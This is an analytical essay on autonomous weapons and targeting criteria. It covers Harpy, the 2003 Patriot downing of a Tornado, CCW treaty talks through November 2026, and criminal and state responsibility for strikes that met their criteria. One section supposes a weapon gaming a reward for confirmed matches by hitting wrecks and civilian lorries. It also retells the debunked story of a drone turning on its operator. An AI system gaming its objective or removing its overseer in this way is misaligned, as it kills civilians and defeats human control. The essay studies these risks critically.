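The risk of hitting civilians also grows with the number of munitions launched. If each has a one in ten chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, a commander who launches ten has a 65% chance of at least one such error, provided the errors are independent. But identical munitions over the same valley are likely to make the same errors, so the commander may see none on most days and several at once on others.

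### Judging a strike before anyone knows the target

The ICRC considers that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, because that is the last point at which a person can make the legal assessments. The user must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon could carry out will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and time in which it is active. This is only possible if little could happen that the user did not expect.

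How reliably a sensor profile identifies a lawful target depends largely on the type of target. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature and remain so from one hour to the next. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned is a military objective only while the army is using it, and a weapon that looks for lorries of that shape may hit one full of people fleeing. It is even harder to tell from sensor readings whether a person is a lawful target. A soldier putting down his rifle to surrender may produce much the same readings as one about to fire, and one who is wounded may become protected within seconds. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict all others to objects that are military by nature.

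Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disagrees that the checks can be completed before activation. He argues that the duty to verify a target under Additional Protocol I concerns the actual person or object under attack. An operator can establish in advance that tanks of a certain model are military objectives, but nobody can verify a particular tank that the weapon has not yet found. The duty therefore continues after activation, when only the machine can act on it.

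If a machine's match can count as part of verifying a target, a well-tested profile might largely meet the duty. If only a person can verify a target, the user has to confine the weapon to places where almost nothing but a target could match the profile, which is roughly what the ICRC recommends.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the critics misunderstand distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how armed forces develop and use them. The argument has some merit, because distinction forbids attacks directed at civilians and indiscriminate attacks but doesn't require a weapon that never makes a mistake, and soldiers make mistakes too. It seems strong for a gun that defends a warship on the open sea, but is much weaker for a munition that searches for human shapes in a town, where the user has little idea who will match the profile.

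### Harpy

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. IAI's brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars. It finds them by their emissions. The person who launches it does not have to know which radar it will hit, or whether there is a radar in the area.

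This is close to the easiest case for an autonomous weapon, since an air defence radar is a military objective by nature and its signal is quite distinctive. But airports, weather services and ships also use radar, and whether a Harpy would attack one of theirs depends on how closely the signal has to match the stored profile. The brochure advertises "wide RF coverage", meaning that the seeker picks up a broad range of radio frequencies. That does not make the weapon indiscriminate, because a seeker can receive many signals and accept only a few. IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" in the brochure but does not give a false alarm rate. The danger to civilian radars is inferred from how the weapon works, not from a reported strike.

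A perfect match would still leave some legal questions open. If an air force uses an airport's radar to direct its fighters, the radar can become a military objective, but its signal stays the same. The signal also doesn't show who lives next to the antenna, so the launching unit has to assess the expected harm to bystanders for every place where the Harpy might find a radar.

Like fighters who change their phone habits, air defence crews can adapt to the profile by switching off their radars when they know such a weapon is overhead. Airport controllers with aircraft in the air cannot do this, so a larger share of the radars still transmitting would be civilian.

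Newer loitering munitions have moved away from targeting radars, as Bode and Watts (2023) describe in *Loitering munitions*, a post on the ICRC's blog. The Russian Lancet-3, for example, can attack various kinds of object, some of which may not be military by nature. Of the 24 models Bode and Watts discuss, 14 have target profiles for people, and the makers of 18 advertise them for use in populated areas. These figures show what the makers expect customers to want, but not that any of the 14 has attacked people without an operator's approval.

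### The Tornado shot down in March 2003

Radar crews also have to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions as the Harpy does but arrive much faster. The American Patriot air defence system used a profile to recognise them. On 23 March 2003 local time, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that fitted the profile, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

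The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and its pilot had just begun to descend. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment queried the aircraft's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which is supposed to reply automatically with a code, but received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, as their rules allowed.

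The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, so the criteria were "very broad". An aircraft descending to land with an IFF that wasn't working met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

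Broad criteria appeal to a crew that fears missing a real missile, but the harm they cause depends on what is in the sky. If the enemy has no anti-radiation missiles, every match is a false alarm, even if the system rarely makes mistakes.

The board found several contributory factors, as it usually does after an accident:

| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Patriot's criteria | Too broad for the known Iraqi threat |
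| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to prevent an attack on a friendly aircraft in self-defence |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and practised on generic threats more than on spotting false alarms |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace |
| Patriot's IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two modes the board examined |
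| The Tornado's IFF | A fault, most likely in the power supply, which the aircrew did not know about |
| Routes and airspace | Planners had not taken the positions of Patriot batteries into account |
| Instructions to aircrew | Misleading about flying without IFF |

The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working without its own links to headquarters. The Patriot was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, since its crew decided to launch. They had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they saw only a symbol that already identified the aircraft as a missile, so in practice they were deciding whether to believe the match, and they had learned to trust the symbol.

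More reviewers might not have helped, since they add little protection if they all rely on the same information. According to a *Washington Post* report in the AI Incident Database, Patriot missiles killed an American Navy pilot in April 2003 after operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook his F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile.

American and British officials explained the Tornado's loss differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, and that it attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the British findings to Parliament, said there was no single cause and also named the wide criteria. The British account seems more complete, because a failed transponder explains only why the Tornado did not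 answer. The criteria led the Patriot to classify a descending aircraft that did not answer as a missile. Most of the recommendations in the British summary concern the aircraft, airspace planning and liaison. The Patriot belonged to the US Army, and British liaison officers were to follow up on what the Americans did after their own report.

The dead were allied aircrew, so the strike did not breach the principle of distinction, which protects civilians. The strike is relevant here because the crew, the computer and the rules all performed as intended, but the target was not what the profile was supposed to describe.

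### Profiles that a machine has learned

People wrote the Patriot's criteria, so the board could read them and say what was wrong. With machine learning, engineers instead give a program many labelled images or recordings, and it finds the features that separate targets from everything else. Moyes warns that nobody may be able to tell which features the program uses, and that the things it wrongly matches may not look like the target to a person. If most of the tanks in the training images stand in mud, the program may have partly learned to recognise mud, and testers who don't suspect this have no reason to try it on a tractor in a wet field.

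A program trained to recognize targets usually gives each match a score that looks like a probability. The score is trustworthy only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 matches scored at 90% are right. A program can be well calibrated in the conditions it was trained for and badly wrong in others. For example, it might score 100 objects at 90% in summer, and 90 of them are tanks. In winter, with snow on the ground and the camera at a different angle, it might give another 100 objects the same score when only 30 are tanks. A 90% threshold would accept all 200 objects. Raising the threshold removes matches with lower scores but does little about wrong matches with high scores.

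Moyes (2019) proposed banning weapons that are too complex to control, which could include those with learned profiles whose actual features commanders do not know. Article 36 also suggests banning profiles that change during use, because the commander's legal judgement and any earlier review of the weapon would then have concerned a different profile. The ICRC says that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is like "blind firing". It considers weapons that keep learning after activation likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

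A sensor profile may be reliable even if no one can explain it. A gunner cannot fully explain how he recognises a tank, and thorough testing could give a commander a dependable error rate without any explanation. But the treaty rule that the ICRC proposes requires that users can sufficiently understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects, so good predictions alone would not satisfy it. Requiring more than good predictions makes sense if tests are a poor guide to the battlefield, where conditions change and the enemy is trying to fool the sensor. For a weapon used against missiles over open water, the rule may be stricter than necessary.

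Some developers respond to false matches by adding a second profile for things the weapon must not attack, such as an ambulance or a red cross. Moyes sees several problems with this. An ambulance without visible markings would not match the protective profile. Civilians would have to make themselves recognisable, although the law already requires an attacker to treat people as civilians when in doubt. A commander who trusts the feature may also use the weapon where he otherwise would not, and the feature could then enable more attacks than it stops. Moyes is less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire. He suggests that commanders should make their legal assessments as if such features did not work. The features could still prevent some deaths, but nobody could use them to justify an attack.

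### If a weapon were rewarded for confirmed matches

Some learning systems improve by trial and error, using a score that measures their performance. Specification gaming occurs when such a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. In a familiar example, a program that was supposed to win a video game boat race collected more points by going round in circles and hitting the same bonus targets. The designers had rewarded points because they were easy to count, and training produced the behaviour that earned the most points.

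A weapon could go wrong in the same way if its developers rewarded it for confirmed matches. Suppose they train it in a simulator and award a point for each strike that its own recognition software confirms was on a tank. One version hits ten working tanks. Another hits the same ten tanks, 15 burnt-out wrecks that match the profile and don't move, and ten lorries that it has learned to approach from an angle at which the software mistakes them for tanks. The first version scores 10 points and the second 35. Developers who choose by score will pick the second, even though it wasted 25 of its 35 strikes, ten of them on lorries that may have had civilians inside.

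Deducting points for wrong strikes works only if someone knows which strikes were wrong. In a simulator the programmers know, because they placed the lorries. In a war they would depend on assessments made after the strike, which can be badly wrong. American officials took the fireball in Kabul as proof of a bomb, when it probably came from a propane tank. A weapon rewarded for secondary explosions would learn to favour targets that carry fuel. Fixing the profile before the weapon is used would stop it from learning more such errors in the field, but it would keep any it had learned in training.

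No fielded weapon is known to have pursued a count of targets at the expense of accuracy, but people have. Israeli officers, for example, lowered Lavender's threshold because they had run out of names. A story circulated in 2023 that a US Air Force drone had tried to kill its operator, but it did not happen, and Bode and Watts link to a Forbes article from June of that year that denied it. The story is best read as a thought experiment in which only strikes earn points and the operator can forbid them, so a system would score higher without the operator. It illustrates a flaw in a badly chosen objective and is not evidence about any real drone.

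### Which weapons the rules would cover

The Pentagon sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it last reissued in January 2023, according to the version that Sari cites. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets after activation with no further action from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A Harpy sent to look for radars would count as autonomous. The Patriot that hit the Tornado seems to count as semi-autonomous, because its crew chose to fire at that track, although the error came from the profile. The definitions depend on who selects the target, so they do not capture cases where a person selects it because a computer has misidentified it.

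States have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts has spent much of that time on what it means to identify and select a target. In September 2025 it considered the ICRC's proposal to define identification as a process that "matches a person or object against a pre-determined target profile". The December 2025 draft omitted this wording but kept the idea. Under the June 2026 draft, a weapon counts as autonomous even if people determined in advance the set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if those who plan or carry out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

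Without this clarification, a government could claim that its weapon was not autonomous because a person had written the target profile. It leaves some room for dispute, because commanders will give orders that fall between "that armoured column", which is clearly a specific group, and "any tank that enters this valley today", which probably isn't. Some delegations also worried that the broader wording would cover existing homing missiles, which armed forces can use lawfully.

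The table applies the ICRC's proposed treaty rules to the kinds of weapon described above.

| Weapon | What sets off the strike | Treatment under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence gun | The radar track of an incoming missile | Allowed, within limits on place, time and supervision |
| Harpy | Emissions from a radar | Allowed within the same limits, if it attacks only military radars and no civilians are present |
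| Munition for lorries that soldiers have taken over | The shape or heat of a lorry | Not allowed, since lorries of this kind are not military by nature |
| Munition for people | A human shape or movement | Banned |
| Weapon that changes its profile after activation | Whatever it has learned to match | Banned as unpredictable |
| Patriot in March 2003 | The crew's decision, after a computer match | Outside the rules |

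### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had been growing before the conference. At the experts' session in March 2026, the number of states in favour of negotiating from the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 within a week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The expert group's mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. A United Nations transcript shows that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

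The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, but did not get consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian objections over procedure had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

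Early on 21 November 2026, after all-night talks, the conference gave the experts two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts are now to develop an instrument, but states have not agreed to make it binding or decided which target profiles it would prohibit.

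An instrument based on the June draft would also exclude systems that only recommend targets, because a person still decides whether to attack. The ICRC's paper excludes them too. Both exclusions apply to Lavender, and would apply to SKYNET if anyone had used it to choose whom to strike. In March, Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, called for states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until rules cover these systems too.

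## Legal responsibility when the criteria were met

Existing law already applies to a strike that met its targeting criteria but killed civilians, whatever states decide about autonomous weapons. A court can convict a person of a war crime, or the state whose forces carried out the strike can owe the victims reparation. A conviction requires judges to establish what the person knew and intended, while state responsibility depends only on whether the state's forces did what the law required.

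### What the attacker must have intended

Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 8(2)(e)(i) does the same for conflicts with armed groups. The crime is intentionally directing the attack at civilians, so a soldier who shoots at a man he knows to be a farmer commits it even if he misses. Killing farmers in the sincere belief that they are fighters is not this crime.

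His belief matters because Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that this excludes recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, in which someone foresees that harm may result and accepts the risk. The ICC declined to widen the standard in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Someone can legally intend a result he does not want, but only if he is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, not merely that it might.

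Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. A man who believes he is firing at a fighter does not intend to attack a civilian, so an honest mistake is a complete defence to this charge, even if he was careless. Whether the belief was reasonable matters only as evidence that he held it, because judges are less likely to accept that he held a far-fetched belief.

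The Yugoslavia tribunal used a wider standard when it tried Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. Additional Protocol I treats an attack on civilians as a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The trial judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. When the victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person in the circumstances could have believed the victim was a combatant.

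| What the attacker thought | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I, as read in *Galić* |
|---|---|---|
| He knew the man was a civilian | Crime | Crime, if the man died or suffered serious injury |
| He knew there was a serious risk that the man was a civilian, and fired anyway | Generally no crime | Crime, on the same condition |
| He carelessly believed the man was a fighter | No crime | No crime, unless the carelessness amounted to recklessness |
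| He had good grounds to believe the man was a fighter | No crime | No crime |

The Yugoslavia tribunal has closed, and the ICC is unlikely to try the people behind most of these strikes. The United States and Israel have not joined the ICC, so it can generally try their soldiers only for crimes on the territory of member states, such as Afghanistan. In practice, the soldier's own country usually decides whether to prosecute, and the Pentagon's review of the Kabul strike found no violation of law.

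### Why a match protects the operator

A prosecutor usually has to infer what an operator believed from what he saw and did. A match with approved criteria gives the operator a reason for firing that was recorded before anyone died and that a superior or a lawyer may have checked. To convict him, the prosecutor would have to show that the operator did not believe that reason. This protection is mostly fair, because a drone crew cannot repeat the work of the analysts who told them that a car is part of a bomb plot.

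Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, examines indiscriminate attacks by people who use semi-autonomous weapons or rely on AI to choose targets in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so much depends on whether the crime of attacking civilians can cover people who merely accept the risk of hitting them. According to the Asser Institute's summary, *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo concludes that even this lower standard would often not be enough to convict, because autonomy brings particular risks into targeting and changes the conditions in which people make decisions.

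To accept a risk, a person must be aware of it. A soldier who sees an unarmed man gathering firewood through his rifle scope has reason to doubt that the man is a fighter, but an officer who sees only a name and a score of 92 does not, unless he knows how the score can be wrong. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, so they would have learned very little that a prosecutor could use to show that they had doubts. Even under the *Galić* standard, the prosecutor would have to show that an officer recognised the danger, or suspected it and chose not to check.

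Bo has also asked whether failing to stop a weapon is a crime. Her example, in Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, is an autonomous weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. If the person who launched it is watching and could stop it, he now knows that it is attacking civilians, which he did not know at launch. But Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that liability for committing a crime by omission seems to apply only to crimes defined by their result. The ICC crime is defined as directing an attack, whereas the Protocol's version requires death or serious injury. A prosecutor would therefore have a better chance under the Protocol's definition, in a legal system that treats such a failure to act as equivalent to acting.

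A match should no longer protect an operator from legal responsibility once he has information that contradicts it. If an officer listening to a phone realises that the voice is not the militant's and approves the strike anyway, he cannot attribute his decision to the score.

Knowledge of an error rate is a harder case. If one match in ten is wrong, an officer who approves a single strike takes a 10% risk of attacking the wrong person, which is far from knowing that he will. A commander who approves 100 such strikes should expect about ten to be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that none is wrong is about one in 38,000. The commander is therefore practically certain that some strikes will hit people who are not targets, though no officer under him is certain that his own strike will.

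A commander's certainty that some matches will be wrong probably does not amount to intent under the Rome Statute. A general who orders an offensive knows that some of his soldiers will shoot civilians by mistake, but the order itself is not generally considered a war crime. The commander does not know which matches are wrong, and he would presumably remove them if he did. Whether he could have found them with checks he had time to make seems more relevant. If he could have and did not bother, it is fair to call him reckless, but the ICC's standard does not cover recklessness.

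An unlawful criterion should protect the operator even less, because he may not have made any mistake of fact. If he is ordered to attack every man of fighting age in a district, he may know that he is firing at farmers and wrongly believe that the law allows it. Under Article 32, a mistake about whether conduct is a crime is no defence unless it negates the mental element. Lawyers can argue about whether a mistaken idea of who counts as a civilian does so. Superior orders excuse a subordinate only in narrow circumstances, and never if the order was manifestly unlawful.

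Many disputed criteria are not manifestly unlawful. A pilot who attacks a suspected drug boat, for example, can rely on the Justice Department's classified opinion, even if outside lawyers find its reasoning doubtful. An American court seems very unlikely to convict him for relying on it.

### Those who write, approve or buy the criterion

A commander who writes an unlawful criterion is easier to hold legally responsible than the pilot who applies it. Ordering a war crime is itself a ground of responsibility under the Rome Statute, and a commander who orders attacks on all men of fighting age knows that they include civilians such as farmers. The commander also had time to take advice, and the pilot may not have.

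It is much harder to convict a commander who approves a lawful criterion with poor evidence behind it, such as membership of an armed group inferred from a few phone calls. He wants to attack fighters, so he lacks the intent to attack civilians. Command responsibility looks more promising because it requires less knowledge. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his control if he should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps against them. But his subordinates must have committed a crime. If they all honestly believed the matches were correct, they did not, and he is not liable under this rule, however bad the system he gave them.

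Officials who buy targeting software and engineers who build it are further from the attack. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is responsible only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. A company that sells a tool for finding militants generally intends it for that use, and the ICC can try only individuals. Engineers may also finish their work before any war begins, which makes it harder to connect it with a particular attack.

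At this earlier stage, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A serious review would find out how often a system is wrong and in what conditions. But the duty falls on the state and carries no criminal penalty for an official who skips the review. Whether it covers software that only recommends targets is also open to dispute.

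For most honest errors by engineers and procurement officers, dismissal, military discipline and compensation seem to be better remedies than criminal punishment. This assumes that somebody applies those remedies, and the Pentagon disciplined no one over the Kabul strike.

### The state, and the Ramstein case

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, a state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation if they break the laws of war. Victims do not have to show that anyone intended to harm them, because failing to take feasible steps to verify a target is itself a violation. But if a strike was a reasonable mistake made after proper checks, the state has broken no rule and owes no compensation.

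Victims seldom get a court ruling on which kind of case theirs was. States generally have immunity in each other's courts for what their forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In American courts, Zaidan's claim failed for lack of standing, and the lawsuits over the boat strikes do not appear to have led to a ruling on whether the strikes were lawful.

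Two Yemenis tried to avoid these obstacles by suing Germany, an ally of the United States. An American drone strike had killed two members of their family in the village of Khashamer in 2012. Signals for American drones pass through Ramstein, a US air base in Germany. According to heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling*, the claimants accused Germany of failing in its duty to protect the right to life and physical integrity, which Article 2 of the German constitution guarantees.

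The claimants lost in Cologne, but in March 2019 the higher administrative court in Münster partly reversed that decision. GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) describes a 139-page judgment that examined American drone warfare in detail. The judges found "factual indications" that past strikes in Yemen involving Ramstein had broken international law. They ordered the German government to take appropriate measures to ensure that the United States used the base for lethal strikes in Yemen only in accordance with the law, and to press the Americans to comply if necessary. The Federal Administrative Court then overturned the order, and the claimants went to the Federal Constitutional Court.

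The Constitutional Court rejected their complaint on 15 July 2025. It concluded that Germany had not violated international law by failing to strictly monitor or prevent the strikes (Jones, 2025, *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*).

The court accepted that Germany has a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even when the events take place abroad. According to the headnotes in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), a commentary in a German law journal, this mandate can become a concrete duty to protect under certain conditions, depending on the case. The court required a sufficient connection between the danger and German state authority, and a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the international rules that protect life. The judges saw no serious danger of systematic violations in the lower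 courts' findings. They therefore left open whether Germany had a constitutional responsibility for the American operations, according to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*.

Under this test, one unlawful strike would not oblige Germany to act, and the claimants would have to show a pattern. An unlawful criterion should produce one, because every strike that uses it repeats the same fault. Careless checks under a lawful criterion are harder to challenge, because each strike that kills civilians looks like an isolated error. In either case the best evidence would be the criteria and the error rates. The United States keeps both secret, so families who know only about their own relatives' deaths can hardly prove that violations are systematic.

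The arguments for a high threshold are that Germany did not choose the targets and that a lower one would lead German judges to supervise an ally's war on incomplete information. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported the claimants, thought the court had failed to send a strong signal. ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) stresses that nobody disputes Ramstein's central role in drone missions.

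Their lawyer, Andreas Schüller, was more hopeful in Table.Media's *Ramstein proceedings* (2025), because the judgment allows courts to review violations of international law, even though the requirements are strict. That matters for future claimants with better evidence. For this family, the judgment came thirteen years after the strike and did not settle whether the strike was lawful.

### The school in Minab

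On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials involved in it described the findings in the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

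The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the military's target data still classified it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

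The criterion seems to have been lawful, since a naval facility of the Guard is a military objective. The school met it only because the database listed it as one. The Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data, then recommended the school as a target for the first day. Maven cut work on target lists from the hours it had taken staff in earlier wars to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. The Pentagon had cut its civilian protection teams by roughly 90%, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

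Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. So the staff may have relied on Maven to check the data even though the contract left that to them. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence for reasons to reject a target.

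A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence, because the United States had acted recklessly "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission also said that the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who said the data was outdated did not mention this intelligence, but the two accounts could both be true.

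This finding is close to the *Galić* standard, and recklessness of this kind would probably not be enough for a conviction at the ICC, which neither Iran nor the United States has joined. The finding, as reported, also does not identify who was aware of the risk. The analyst who had noticed the changes is not known to have had any part in the strike, and the people who planned it may never have seen his note. A court deciding state responsibility could ask whether the planners could feasibly have checked a note in another American system, but a criminal court would need one person who knew enough about the risk. The most likely candidate would be someone who knew that many database entries were old but still approved more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours without a fresh check.

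Amnesty International took a different position, saying that a failure to identify the school would indicate gross negligence and a serious violation of humanitarian law. If the attackers knew that the school was next to the compound and did not take all feasible precautions, such as striking at night, they would have acted recklessly, and the attack would require investigation as a war crime. Which of the two positions applies probably depends on whether anyone in the chain knew how old the data was, which the unreleased report might show.

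Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called for full compensation for the victims and independent investigations that hold those responsible to account. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A senior official said, "The United States does not target civilians", which addresses intent but not the failure to verify.

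In October 2026, advisers to Defence Secretary Hegseth were planning to hold back the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials involved in the investigation said the report had been all but complete for several months, but the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on, so the 30 days would not yet have begun.

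## Whether responsibility can be traced to those who set the criteria

When a strike meets its criteria and kills a civilian, the operator, whose job was to check that the target matched, may have done that job correctly. If the criteria were bad, the fault lies with someone else, but it may not be clear with whom. Criminal courts will rarely find the intent they need to convict. Moral blame applies more widely, because people can deserve it for carelessness. But some philosophers argue that machines that learn their own criteria can leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person is fairly responsible for it.

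### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. For ordinary machines, the operating instructions settle who has control by telling the user what to expect. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

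Matthias thinks this arrangement breaks down in stages as machines learn. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. A trained neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, so its makers can find out what it does only by testing it. A machine that keeps learning in use also changes after the tests. Because it learns by trial and error, mistakes are a normal part of how it works, not a defect. Neither its maker nor its user can predict a particular mistake, and Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for it. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, and wants people to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility in morality and law.

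Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, goes further and argues that a type of weapon is unethical to use if usually no one can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for these deaths, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed their family member and why. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. Its programmers could not predict or control this choice, and the commander who sent it out did not make it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

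Sparrow argues that a responsibility gap opens only when a machine chooses its targets for reasons of its own, not whenever a weapon is unpredictable. Neither SKYNET nor Lavender comes close to choosing targets this way. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow thinks the same of existing autonomous weapons. He also warns that having a person approve each attack may not solve the problem. A fighter pilot may depend on a computer display to tell him which aircraft are hostile, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible for the result if the display is wrong.

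### Three replies

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that a nearly autonomous weapon excuses the people who deploy it. Sparrow had compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller answer that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel force in central Africa, is undoubtedly to blame for the killings by its child soldiers, along with the adults who helped him abduct and arm the children.

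Simpson and Müller base their own account of blame on engineering. Before anyone builds a bridge, someone must decide how reliable it has to be, weighing the cost of making it stronger against the harm if it collapses. They call this required reliability the tolerance level. If a bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, he is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it falls because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

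Simpson and Müller would treat autonomous weapons in the same way. Public authorities would decide how reliably a weapon must avoid civilians, engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders would have to use it within its limits. If they all did so, the weapon might still kill some civilians without anyone deserving blame. Simpson and Müller accept this only if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than human forces would, and to as little as the technology allows.

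Another reply accepts that responsibility requires control, but holds that controlling whether the risk exists is enough. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a district does not decide which vehicle it will hit, but the vehicles there would face no risk from it without his order. Philosophers who defend this reply compare him with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, and nobody would excuse him for that reason.

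A commander who means well is like the head of a mountain rescue team who orders a dangerous rescue in which one of the rescuers dies. He may not deserve blame, but he has to explain why he took the risk. Matthias argued that statistical knowledge of such risks does not help to decide who is responsible for a mistake, because even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, a mistake is still possible. This seems too strict. A drunk driver cannot know whether he will meet a pedestrian, but he is responsible if he runs one over.

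Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that an autonomous weapon carries out the decisions of the people who made it rather than making its own, and that those people are responsible for what it does. He finds it incoherent to suppose that a machine makes real decisions but has no responsibility for them.

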